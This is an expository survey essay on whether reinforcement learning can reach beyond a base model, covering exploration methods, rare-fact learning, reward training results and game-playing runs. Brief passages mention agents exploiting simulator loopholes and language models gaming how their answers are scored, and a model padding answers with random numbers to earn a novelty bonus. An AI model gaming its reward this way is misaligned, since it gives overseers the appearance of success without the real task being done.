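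Their simplest illustration is a biased coin that lands on its rare face once in 1,000 tosses on average. If a model learns the odds from 1,000 recorded tosses, there is a 37% chance that the rare face never appears in the record. The model that best fits such a record gives the rare face a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile is only 0.001, because the model misses nothing except the rare face.

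Chen and colleagues use the coin example to show that a model can have a very high loss and still have good coverage. But the high loss matters to anyone interested in the rare face, because this model will never produce it, however many attempts it gets. A language model's softmax would give the rare face some probability above zero, but nothing in the data indicates how much. A model with a good coverage profile reaches most of what the reference distribution contains, weighted by how common it is, but can still miss any particular rare outcome.

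### The price of a poor starting point

A better search method might make up for a poor base model. Foster and colleagues examine this by counting two costs separately: how many answers the learner has to check for reward, and how many it has to sample from a model. Clever exploration can keep the number of checks low even when the base model is poor. But they prove that, in the worst case, any method that gets its answers by sampling needs at least roughly this many samples:

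min( C_cov, e^(R_max/β) )

The coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any answer's probability relative to the base model. Informally, it is how many answers one must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. If the penalty is weak and the only right answer has a base probability of one in a million, C_cov is close to a million. The other term reflects how far the penalty lets any answer's probability rise, and R_max in that term is the highest possible reward.

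The result holds even if the learner can sample from any policy it could train, as well as from the base model. It covers a simplified kind of model, similar to a network in which training changes only the last layer. Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, which uses extra samples from the base model to narrow the search. It needs few reward checks, and its computation grows only moderately with C_cov. They prove that methods that change only the training objective cannot efficiently match this performance.

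However, the learner can need far fewer attempts if it can return to a half-finished answer and explore from there. Under some further assumptions, the number of attempts then depends on the base model's coverage of single tokens instead of whole answers. If a solution consists of 20 decisions, each with a base probability of one half, the whole solution comes up about once in a million attempts, while each decision on its own comes up about half the time. Low coverage of whole answers therefore makes many attempts necessary mainly when the learner has to complete an answer before it gets any feedback.

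### How rare knowledge gets into a model

Facts are a good test of what pre-training contributes, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthplace by reasoning. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many pre-training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

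People who could read the relevant text did best on questions with few documents, so the rarer questions were not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model from scratch. It did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents, which suggests that the documents caused the difference.

The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training pushes a model towards a fact, on average, in proportion to how often the fact appears. But *LMEnt* (2025) found that models also learned some facts that appeared ten times or fewer and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. The timing of a fact's first appearance may be one reason.

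Model size matters most for rare facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, compared models of different sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on frequent facts but differed clearly on rare ones.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why a small network can fail to learn a rare task. In its simplified model, a network has room for a fixed number of features and keeps those with the highest utility, which is how often a task appears multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and a rare one 1%, and the features of each task help by 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Nine features of the common task then have a higher utility than the best feature of the rare one, so a network with room for nine features learns nothing about the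 rare task, however much data it sees.

Huang and colleagues trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. They varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch of training data to one example every ten batches. When the tasks were rare, only the larger models learned them. In the smaller models, updates from ordinary text erased what the model had learned from one example before the next one arrived. When the same number of examples came in widely spaced bursts, the models learned less.

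This supports the idea that a larger pre-training budget can widen a model's reach, but network size matters as well as the amount of data. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples of a rare task may be cheaper than building a larger model. They did not test models trained on far more data than usual for their size, so the claim that some things will always be beyond a small model's reach rests on the simplified model and on extrapolated trends.

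Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, looked for the same pattern in 38 finished models, which they asked for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. A confabulation is a made-up answer, such as a paper that does not exist. They scored the references for accuracy and relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and for 16 of the models they fitted the formula

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

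P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. According to this formula, making a model ten times larger offsets having about 1,600 times fewer works on the topic.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size that Smith and colleagues tested, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the school dropout topic, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has.

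In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that high accuracy on rare facts might take a quadrillion parameters, 20 times the figure above. The two estimates are for different tasks, and both go far beyond the data. Smith and colleagues could only observe existing models, and the formula leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained. But their results agree with the earlier work on the direction of the effect, which Huang's controlled experiments also support.

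*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites evidence that models retain fewer facts after later stages of fine-tuning, so reward training might even shrink the part of a model's reach that depends on factual knowledge.

The case for this view is strong for facts. A reward can make a model more likely to recall a name it learned only weakly, but it cannot supply a name that was never in the data. Reasoning is a harder case, because a new proof can consist entirely of steps that appeared in the data.

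### Reweighting can lose problems or gain them

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, build a theory for reasoning by splitting each answer into two stages. The model first chooses a strategy z from a fixed library and then carries it out to produce an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

When training rewards a strategy on one problem, the model also becomes more likely to choose it on similar problems. For each new problem, training favours the strategies that worked most widely on similar training problems. Cheng and colleagues prove that, as the penalty approaches zero, the trained model chooses only among these favoured strategies, in the same proportions as the base model did.

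For example, a test might have 80 problems that only algebra can solve and 20 that only geometry can solve. On every problem, the base model chooses algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10%, and it carries out both perfectly. It solves 74% of the test with one attempt per problem and almost 100% with 100 attempts. Training that uses only algebra problems then teaches it to choose algebra every time. It now solves 80% of the test with either one attempt per problem or 100, because it never tries geometry.

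Reweighting can also have the opposite effect. Suppose the base model chooses geometry only once in 10,000 attempts. It solves about 80% of the test with one attempt and barely more with 100. If the training set includes geometry problems similar to those in the test, training can teach the model to choose geometry for such problems and algebra for the others. It then solves the whole test on the first attempt, although both strategies were in its library from the start.

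Cheng and colleagues turn these two cases into general conditions. Let α be a share of the test problems and N the number of attempts, with N greater than log(4/α). They assume that the model carries out valid strategies perfectly.

- The base model solves more problems in N attempts, by a margin of more than α/2, if training removes every valid strategy for at least a share α of the problems, and if the base model's success rate was above log(4/α)/N on all but at most a share α/4.
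- The trained model solves more, by a margin of more than α/4, if the base model's success rate was at most 1/(4N) on at least a share α of the problems, and if training lifts the rate above log(4/α)/N on all but at most a share α/4.

With α = 0.2 and N = 1,000, the upper threshold for the success rate is about 0.003 and the lower one is 0.00025. The base model scores more than 10 percentage points higher than the trained model if its success rate was above 0.003 on at least 95% of all problems and training removes every valid strategy for a fifth of the problems. The trained model scores more than 5 points higher if the base model's success rate was at or below 0.00025 on a fifth of the problems and, after training, the rate is above 0.003 on at least 95% of all problems.

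A trained model can solve more problems in N attempts without having learned any new strategy. Part of the dispute over whether reward training "expands" a model's abilities is therefore about what "expands" means. Cheng and colleagues found answers whose strategy was missing from 16 base-model samples, but 16 samples are too few to tell a new strategy from a rare one.

The theory overstates how easily reward training can strengthen rare strategies. It assumes that training follows the exact average effect of reward over all possible answers, so even a strategy with a probability of one in a trillion contributes a little. In real training with groups of 16 answers, a strategy the model chooses once in 10,000 attempts appears in only about one group in 625.

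### Can small changes add up to something new?

One objection is that training happens in many steps, and each step changes what the model samples next. Suppose a solution needs four ideas, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The base model would produce all four together once in a trillion attempts. If training on easier problems rewards each idea separately and raises its probability to one half, the full solution comes up once in 16 attempts. Each step only reweights something the model already sampled, but the result is far beyond the base model's practical reach.

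This works only if the model can combine what it has learned separately. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. The first operation turns 48213 into 82134, and the second turns 82134 into 12134. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind.

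Qu taught three small language models to perform each of two operations almost perfectly but never showed them a mixture of the two. Before reward training, none solved any of 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts each. Qu then trained each model with 150 steps of GRPO, rewarding only fully correct solutions, and repeated the training three times. The two Qwen models still solved nothing. The third model, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to an average of 48% with a single attempt.

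Qu later found a likely reason in Gemma's training logs. Before reward training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes seem to have been enough for training to build on.

The Gemma result goes against the strongest form of the view, in which the trained model can solve only what the base model already solved in a reasonable number of attempts. Gemma's success rate on mixed problems was too low for the test to detect before reward training made it high. But the result fits the weaker claim that training needs at least an occasional success to start from. The Qwen models knew both operations, but this didn't help them as long as they never combined the two correctly.

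That changed when Qu showed Qwen3-1.7B examples of mixed problems. With 100 examples, the model solved 6% of the test problems in one attempt, and the same reward training raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, it solved 75% before reward training and 99% after.

Models that had never practised the second operation on its own gained nothing from 100 mixed examples. After 300, they solved at most 0.5% of the test problems in one attempt, and reward training raised this to between 17% and 40%. They still almost always failed at the second operation by itself, so anyone testing the skills separately would have wrongly concluded that reward training had nothing to improve.

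The models are small and the task is artificial, and Qu notes that real reasoning rarely splits into such clear parts. Still, 100 well-chosen examples gave Qwen3-1.7B the start that 150 steps of reward training had not produced.

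## The view that steering matters more than the amount of search

The 100 mixed examples helped Qwen3-1.7B because they contained something its own attempts had never produced. Supporters of the third view consider this normal, and think that where a system searches matters more than how much it searches. Amin and colleagues distinguish undirected exploration, which picks actions at random, from directed exploration, which uses what the system has already seen to look for states it has rarely visited. Supporters of the third view expect directed search to reach states that no practical amount of random search would find.

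### The combination lock

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) illustrates the problem with a combination lock, which works like the maze with ten forks but has H steps. At each step, one of two actions leads onward and the other ends the run. The only reward comes at the last step.

Random actions open the lock with probability 1/2^H, so random search needs about 2^H runs on average, or about a million when H = 20. Doubling the budget lets random search open a lock one step longer, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about ten steps.

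*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that ε-greedy exploration, a common compromise, does not help. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes takes a random one. Before the first reward every estimate is zero, so in effect all its actions are random. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a harder lock with ten actions at each of 100 steps, where the probability that random actions earn the full reward is 10^−100, too low for any search budget.

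Now suppose the system remembers which actions ended a run. It repeats the correct actions it knows and guesses whenever it reaches an unfamiliar step. A wrong guess ends the run but reveals the right action, since each step has only two. Each failed run therefore teaches it at least one correct action, so a 20-step lock opens within 21 runs, and in 11 on average. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives a similar shortcut for a related puzzle and notes that it does not extend to other problems.

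The shortcut works only if the system can see how far it got. If it found out that a combination was wrong only after all 20 actions, it would have to try combinations one by one. Memory would then only prevent repeats, and opening the lock would still take about half a million tries on average.

### A bonus that shrinks with each visit

Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, analyse a more general method, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions:

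1. The system keeps an estimate, for every action in every state, of the total reward still to come. All estimates start at H, the most that a run of H steps could earn if every step paid 1.
2. In each state, it takes the action with the highest estimate.
3. It then updates that estimate using the reward it received, the best estimate in the next state and a bonus.

On the t-th visit, the update is

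new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + best next estimate + bonus)

where α = (H + 1)/(H + t) and the bonus is proportional to 1/√t. The bonus on the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus on the first.

In the lock, a wrong action leads nowhere, so its estimate falls over repeated visits. A right action leads to a step whose actions still have high estimates, and the update passes some of that value back. The system therefore keeps heading for the deepest step it knows until it has tried both actions there, even before it has earned any reward. At that stage, ε-greedy exploration with estimates of zero has no value to pass back.

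Jin and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the method loses while it learns. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its average shortfall per run after K runs is at most

√(H^5 · S · A / K)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The number of runs needed therefore grows roughly as H^5 instead of 2^H.

For short locks, this guarantee allows more runs than random search needs. At each step, the system is either still on the right path or off it, so S = 2 and A = 2. Getting the average shortfall down to 1/2 then takes about 16·H^5 runs. When H = 20, that is 51 million runs, while random search needs about a million. At H = 100, the guarantee is about 160 billion runs, while random search needs about 10^30. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible environment, so the method may do much better on a simple lock. The theory does establish that steering needs fewer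 runs than random search once the rewarded sequence is long enough.

The method also needs a count for every state, which is no use in a video game where the exact same screen may never appear twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They train a model to estimate how probable each screen is, and check how much a screen's probability rises after the model has seen it once more. If the probability goes from ρ to ρ′, then, in the form that *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gives,

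pseudo-count ≈ 1 / (ρ′/ρ − 1)

and the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the pseudo-count. If one more look doubles a screen's probability, the pseudo-count is 1 and so is the bonus. If the probability rises by only 1%, the pseudo-count is 100 and the bonus is 0.1.

Researchers tested such bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, jump across platforms and avoid an enemy before earning the first points. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a well-known learning system with ε-greedy exploration still scored 0 after 200 million frames. A system with a count-based bonus visited 15 of the 24 rooms.

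### Returning before exploring

A bonus has a weakness because it disappears as the system collects it. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways this kind of search goes wrong. In detachment, the system loses track of a promising area and has no remaining incentive to go back. In derailment, it tries to go back, but its random exploratory actions throw it off course.

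Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has reached and repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, for example by loading a saved copy of the game.
3. Explore from there, for example with random actions.
4. Add any new kinds of state to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If a known kind of state turns up again by a shorter or higher-scoring route, keep the better route.

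The loop solves the lock quickly even if it picks steps from the archive at random and tries one random action each time. With k steps in the archive, it picks the deepest one once in k tries and then guesses right half the time, so getting one step further takes 2k tries on average. For H = 20, the whole lock takes an average of 420 tries, compared with about a million for random search. For H = 40, it takes 1,640, compared with about a trillion.

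In Atari games, Ecoffet and colleagues grouped screens that looked alike after heavy shrinking and treated each group as one state. Go-Explore's loop produces a list of actions that worked once, so a second stage uses these examples to train a network to play well even when the game responds slightly unpredictably. On Montezuma's Revenge, the trained networks averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under the same rules and 4,753 for an average human. On Pitfall, where earlier systems had scored no points under these rules, Go-Explore averaged 6,954.

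A simulated robot arm allows a more direct comparison between steering and budget. The arm earned a reward only for picking up an object and putting it on a particular shelf. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, earned no reward in a billion frames. A system with a count-based bonus, which used the same description of states as Go-Explore, also earned no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore's exploration stage. It reached only a fraction of the kinds of state that Go-Explore found.

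That is strong evidence that a fiftyfold budget can fail to make up for a worse search method, although both systems were steered to some degree. But Go-Explore could load saved states in this test, while the other system had to start each run from the beginning. Jin and colleagues point out that exploration is much easier when a learner can start from any state. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained policy to return to earlier states, so the approach does not require loading saved states, but the robot experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from the archive and how much from loading.

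### Aiming for coverage directly

A count bonus keeps changing as the system learns, so it does not say what a well-explored environment would look like. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, start by defining that. They look for a collection of policies, one of which runs at random each time, such that no other policy often visits states that the collection rarely visits. Their measure, L1-Coverage, is

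Ψ(p) = max over π of E_π[ d_π / (d_p + ε·d_π) ]

Here d_π is the probability that a policy π is in a given state and takes a given action at a given step, and d_p is the same probability for the collection p. E_π is the average over the states and actions that π visits. A low value is good. The small number ε keeps the ratio from going above 1/ε.

For example, suppose that for each of three rooms, some policy can reach it every time. One collection goes to the first room in 98% of runs and to the others in 1% each. A policy that always goes to the third room visits it 100 times as often as this collection does, so the measure is about 100. A collection that divides its runs equally scores about 3, the best possible. If there is also a fourth room that even the best policy enters only once in 1,000 runs, missing it adds at most 0.1 to the measure when ε = 0.01.

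L1-Coverage therefore favours states that are rare under the current policy but common under some other policy. It gives little weight to states that are rare under every policy, so it would not help much in finding a crash that needs an unlikely coincidence outside the system's control.

To improve the measure, Amortila and colleagues build the collection one policy at a time. Each time, they assign high rewards to states that the earlier policies seldom visited, train a new policy on these rewards and add it to the collection.

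MountainCar is a small standard problem in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In this problem, L1-Coverage reached about twice as many distinct states as either random actions or a method that maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly the visits are spread across states. It was also the only one of the three to explore both hills.

The maximum-entropy method had the higher entropy, although it reached fewer states. This can happen because entropy depends on how evenly a method divides its time among states, as well as on how many it visits. A method that divides its time equally among 10 states has an entropy of 2.30. A method that visits 20 states, but spends 60% of its time in one and divides the rest equally among the others, has an entropy of 1.85. A developer who monitors entropy as a sign of good exploration could therefore prefer the narrower search.

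The experiment is a small proof of concept. MountainCar's states consist only of a position and a speed, so they are easy to count on a grid, and the method used known rules of the environment. Amortila and colleagues plan a larger test against established exploration methods, but for now the case for L1-Coverage in complex environments is mainly theoretical.

### Changing the penalty for unfamiliar text

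In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the base model keeps language models close to familiar answers. That penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages log(new probability / base probability) over the trained model's answers. They propose replacing it with the forward KL divergence, which averages log(base probability / new probability) over the base model's answers.

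Suppose the base model gives a good answer once in 1,000 attempts and a bad one otherwise, and training raises the probability of the good answer to 50%. The reverse divergence is then 2.76 and the forward divergence is 0.69. If the good answer had started at one in a million, the reverse divergence would be 6.21 and the forward divergence would still be 0.69. The reverse divergence penalizes making an answer common more heavily the rarer it was in the base model, while the forward divergence mainly penalizes dropping answers that the base model gives often.

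Deng and colleagues tested two versions of their method. RAPO-light combines GRPO with the forward penalty and a term that rewards entropy. RAPO also flattens the base model's probabilities where the reward is low. The table shows the share of questions solved within 1,024 attempts on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. The models are versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the GRPO column shows results from training with the usual reverse penalty.

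| Model and test | Base | GRPO | RAPO-light | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, AIME 2024 | 64.6% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 63.0% |
| 3B, AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 64.6% | 70.6% | 65.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 77.7% | 74.4% | 68.8% | 80.9% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 64.6% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 71.4% |

The better of the two new versions beats GRPO in every row, but which version is better varies, and each falls below the base model once. The tests have only 30 and 29 questions, so one question is worth more than three percentage points. The largest gain over GRPO, on AIME 2025 with the 7B model, is about four questions. Deng and colleagues also report that the advantage shrinks when the number of attempts is small.

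The 7B model trained with RAPO solved 48% of the AIME 2025 questions that the base model had failed in all 2,048 attempts, compared with 17% after GRPO. The base model scores zero on these questions because they were selected for its failures, and it might well have solved some of them in another 2,048 attempts. The comparison between the two trained models is fairer, though it uses even fewer questions than the full test.

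Their explanation is also open to doubt. They set the penalty's strength to 0.001. At that strength, ideal reweighting under the usual penalty could multiply a correct answer's probability by up to e^1000, more than enough for any answer a model could write. So the usual penalty is very unlikely to have put good answers out of reach in principle. The forward penalty does not direct the model's search, and it may have helped mainly by discouraging the model from dropping approaches it already used.

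### What counts as new in a text

A count bonus depends on identifying new states, but in text nearly every state is new. If two proofs differ by one comma, their states differ from that comma onwards. A method that counted exact texts would reward a reworded proof as much as a proof with a new idea.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, compare meanings instead. A small network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The bonus for a new answer is

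bonus = 1 − (highest similarity to an earlier or parallel answer) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

ExTra gives a correct answer a bonus of 0.05 if its similarity to a known one is 0.95, and a bonus of 0.4 if the similarity is 0.6. It adds this bonus to the advantage that GRPO has already calculated. When every answer in a group is correct, their advantages differ only because of the bonus.

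When every answer in a group is wrong, ExTra cuts the failed answers into partial solutions, picks one, and later has the model continue from it. This resembles Go-Explore's return step. Returning to an earlier state is easy for a language model because it only requires putting the partial solution back into the prompt.

Hu and colleagues show why this can reduce the number of attempts needed. The success rate from scratch is the average of the success rates after each possible opening, weighted by how often the model writes that opening. If the model writes one opening 10% of the time, and that opening leads to a correct answer 5% of the time while the others never do, then one in 200 fresh attempts succeeds on average, compared with one in 20 attempts that continue from the good opening.

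It is hard to recognise a good partial solution when nothing has succeeded yet. ExTra chooses the one that the model wrote with the least uncertainty about each next token. To test this rule, Hu and colleagues took 600 partial solutions to 22 problems and had the model finish each one 16 times. Within a problem, the correlation between uncertainty and success was −0.23, which was the strongest of the 21 signals they tried but still weak. They also chose problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, so the test is weak evidence about problems it has never solved.

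The table gives the average results on six sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| GRPO + continuing from partial solutions | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| GRPO + novelty bonus | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| ExTra (both) | 52.0% | 73.2% |

On its own, continuing from partial solutions slightly reduced the share of problems solved in 16 attempts, perhaps because it led the model back to similar openings. It helped only when combined with the novelty bonus, which kept the answers more varied. ExTra produced a much smaller gain on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, raising that share from 77.2% to 79.8%.

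ExTra used about 136,000 prompts in training, compared with 128,000 for GRPO, so the number of prompts explains little of the difference in their results. DAPO, which samples more to replace uniform groups, used 392,000 prompts, almost three times as many as ExTra, but solved only 63.6% of problems in 16 attempts. On these tasks, using prompts more selectively worked better than doing more undirected sampling.

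Hu and colleagues did not use a drift penalty in any of these runs, but the answers still became less varied under plain GRPO. The penalty that Deng and colleagues criticise therefore cannot be the only cause of narrowing. *ExTra* does not compare the trained models with the starting model over many attempts, so its results show an improvement on ordinary reward training, but not that the trained models solve problems the starting model could not.

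### Novelty that leads nowhere

A system that earns a bonus for new states can collect it without making progress. A television that shows random static produces a new image at every moment, so a robot with a bonus for new images might watch it forever instead of exploring. A language model could similarly collect a bonus for new answers by adding random numbers to them.

ExTra avoids this by giving the bonus only for correct answers, so the model gains nothing from varied nonsense. But when Hu and colleagues made the bonus five times larger, the share of problems solved in 16 attempts fell to 60.9%, lower than with no bonus.

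But this safeguard gives up much of what made the count bonus useful. In the combination lock, the count bonus leads the system forward before it has earned any reward. A bonus that depends on success would stay at zero until the system opened the lock by chance. ExTra's bonus helps a model find more ways to solve a problem it has already solved, but to find the first solution, the model has to rely on the weaker rule for choosing partial solutions.

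For the hardest problems, researchers therefore have to choose between a signal that can lead the search off course and one that starts too late. This is less of a problem in games, where reaching a new room is usually progress, than in text, where most new sentences are not.

### Steering depends on a description of states

Every method in this section needs a way to decide which states are alike. Go-Explore fails if each frame counts as a separate kind of state, because the archive fills with near-duplicates. It also fails if all frames count as the same kind, because no frame after the first counts as new.

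The choice of state representation can matter as much as the search method. Ecoffet and colleagues kept the same basic loop but replaced the shrunken screens with hand-picked features, such as the room number, the character's position and the keys it held. The average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose fortyfold, from 43,791 to 1,731,645, beating the human record of 1.2 million. With hand-picked features, the search also reached all 255 rooms of Pitfall.

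This is evidence that steering is important, but some of the credit belongs to people who already knew which features of the game mattered. Nobody has a comparable list of features for an unsolved mathematical problem.

Defenders of steering can reply that programs can find usable descriptions themselves. Go-Explore automatically adjusted how it shrank the game's screen images, without knowledge of the particular game, and still beat earlier systems. For text, ExTra took its embeddings from an existing general-purpose network. It solved 73.2% of problems within 16 attempts using these embeddings, compared with 68.2% when counting new four-word sequences.

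Amortila and colleagues reply with a proof that, if many different images come from a few underlying situations, the number of runs their method needs depends on the number of situations rather than the number of images. However, the proof assumes that the learner starts with a set of candidate models of the environment, or of certain probability ratios within it, that includes a correct one.

That description usually comes from human knowledge or earlier training. Steering therefore partly uses existing knowledge, so the case for it is closer to the view that pre-training determines what search can reach than supporters of steering tend to suggest.

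### A counterexample that blind search would hardly find

The Jacobian conjecture was a famous open problem about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near a point. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first one (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*).

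On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that breaks the rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

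Tao said that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. For example, a map in three dimensions with terms up to degree three has 60 coefficients. If each can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 4 × 10^28 maps, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than a trillion years to check them all. Allowing larger coefficients or higher degrees adds vastly more maps.

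The quantity view should do best here, because a computer can recognise a success almost immediately. Even so, trying maps at random would have been hopeless, so something must have narrowed the search. But Tao's remark is not evidence for explicit exploration methods over pre-training, because a model that has learned a lot of algebra already gives promising maps a far higher probability than a random generator would, even without a novelty bonus or an archive.

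## What large game-playing runs found and missed

With the Jacobian counterexample, it is hard to separate what the model learned in pre-training from how it searched. But pre-training can't explain what many game-playing systems find, because they start from random play. Researchers can also often count the states these systems visit. Some of the largest runs used no novelty bonus, so they are a good test of whether a large budget is enough on its own to reach rare states.

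### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 whenever they were all out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

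Six strategies appeared, each in response to the one before:

| Stage | New strategy | Episodes (games) played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use a ramp to jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
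| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | After stage 5 |

Box surfing exploits an oversight in the simulation. An agent can move itself even when it is off the ground, and if it is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the shelter. Agents can learn to exploit such loopholes in a simulator's physics, just as language models learn to exploit loopholes in how their answers are scored.

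Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box surfing appeared only after about 270 million more episodes, so a team that stopped at 200 million would have had no sign that the agents could learn anything more. This supports the quantity view, because the agents developed new behaviour with the same learning method and no novelty bonus.

But competition partly guided exploration in hide-and-seek. When the hiders simply run away, a seeker gains little by standing on a ramp. Once they have a shelter, a ramp beside its wall becomes one of the most valuable places in the game for a seeker. Each new strategy changes which states are worth visiting, and the next useful discovery is often only a few steps from what the agents can already do. A combination-lock problem provides no such guidance, because the system gets no reward until it completes the last step.

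Baker and colleagues found that batch size, the amount of experience that goes into each update of the network, also mattered. With the default of 64,000 chunks of ten steps each, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the fourth stage. (The figure of 110 million in the timeline above is approximate.) Larger batches shortened the training time. Halving the default to 32,000 hardly changed the number of episodes, but runs with batches of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged.

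Smaller batches give noisier estimates of which actions helped, which may have hidden the effect of occasional successes. Baker and colleagues do not test this explanation. Their experiment also varied the batch size rather than the total number of episodes, so it doesn't show how the length of a run affects which strategies agents find.

They also compared competition with a visit-count bonus, using the movement of agents and boxes as a rough measure of useful exploration. When the count included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When it also included details such as rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less, so the bonus worked well only if someone had chosen which details to count.

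Competition produced strategies without such a list, but it still required a suitable world. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer of the six strategies appeared. They also think this world is unlikely to produce a seventh, so a larger budget would probably have led to few new strategies, if any.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, also learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human in normal play.

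In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. KataGo often misjudges a large group that forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. It can treat such a *cyclic group* as safe when the opponent is about to capture it.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested a cause in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. Each layer of the network passes information only between neighbouring points, so a natural way to count liberties is to add them up along a chain of stones. If the chain forms a ring, this method can count the same liberties more than once. In test positions, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared when Wu broke the ring, even if the stones inside it stayed surrounded.

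Wu estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. The simple way of counting therefore almost always works, and replacing it with a more complicated one would do little to improve results in training.

If rings occurred in one game in 2,000, a training run of ten million games would include about 5,000 with rings. But the other 9,995,000 games would influence the network far more, so reaching a state a few thousand times may not be enough to learn how to handle it. Small language models failed to learn rare tasks in Huang's experiments for a similar reason.

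Self-play can also keep a mistake hidden. If KataGo wrongly rates a ring as safe, the copy it is playing against does too, and is unlikely to attack it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests that playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration.

The hide-and-seek agents also shared one network, so sharing a network does not always prevent discoveries. One likely difference is how soon an accidental success is rewarded. A seeker that happens to ride a box to the shelter earns reward in the same game. A Go player attacking a ring may have to make dozens of moves that look pointless to anyone who believes the ring is safe.

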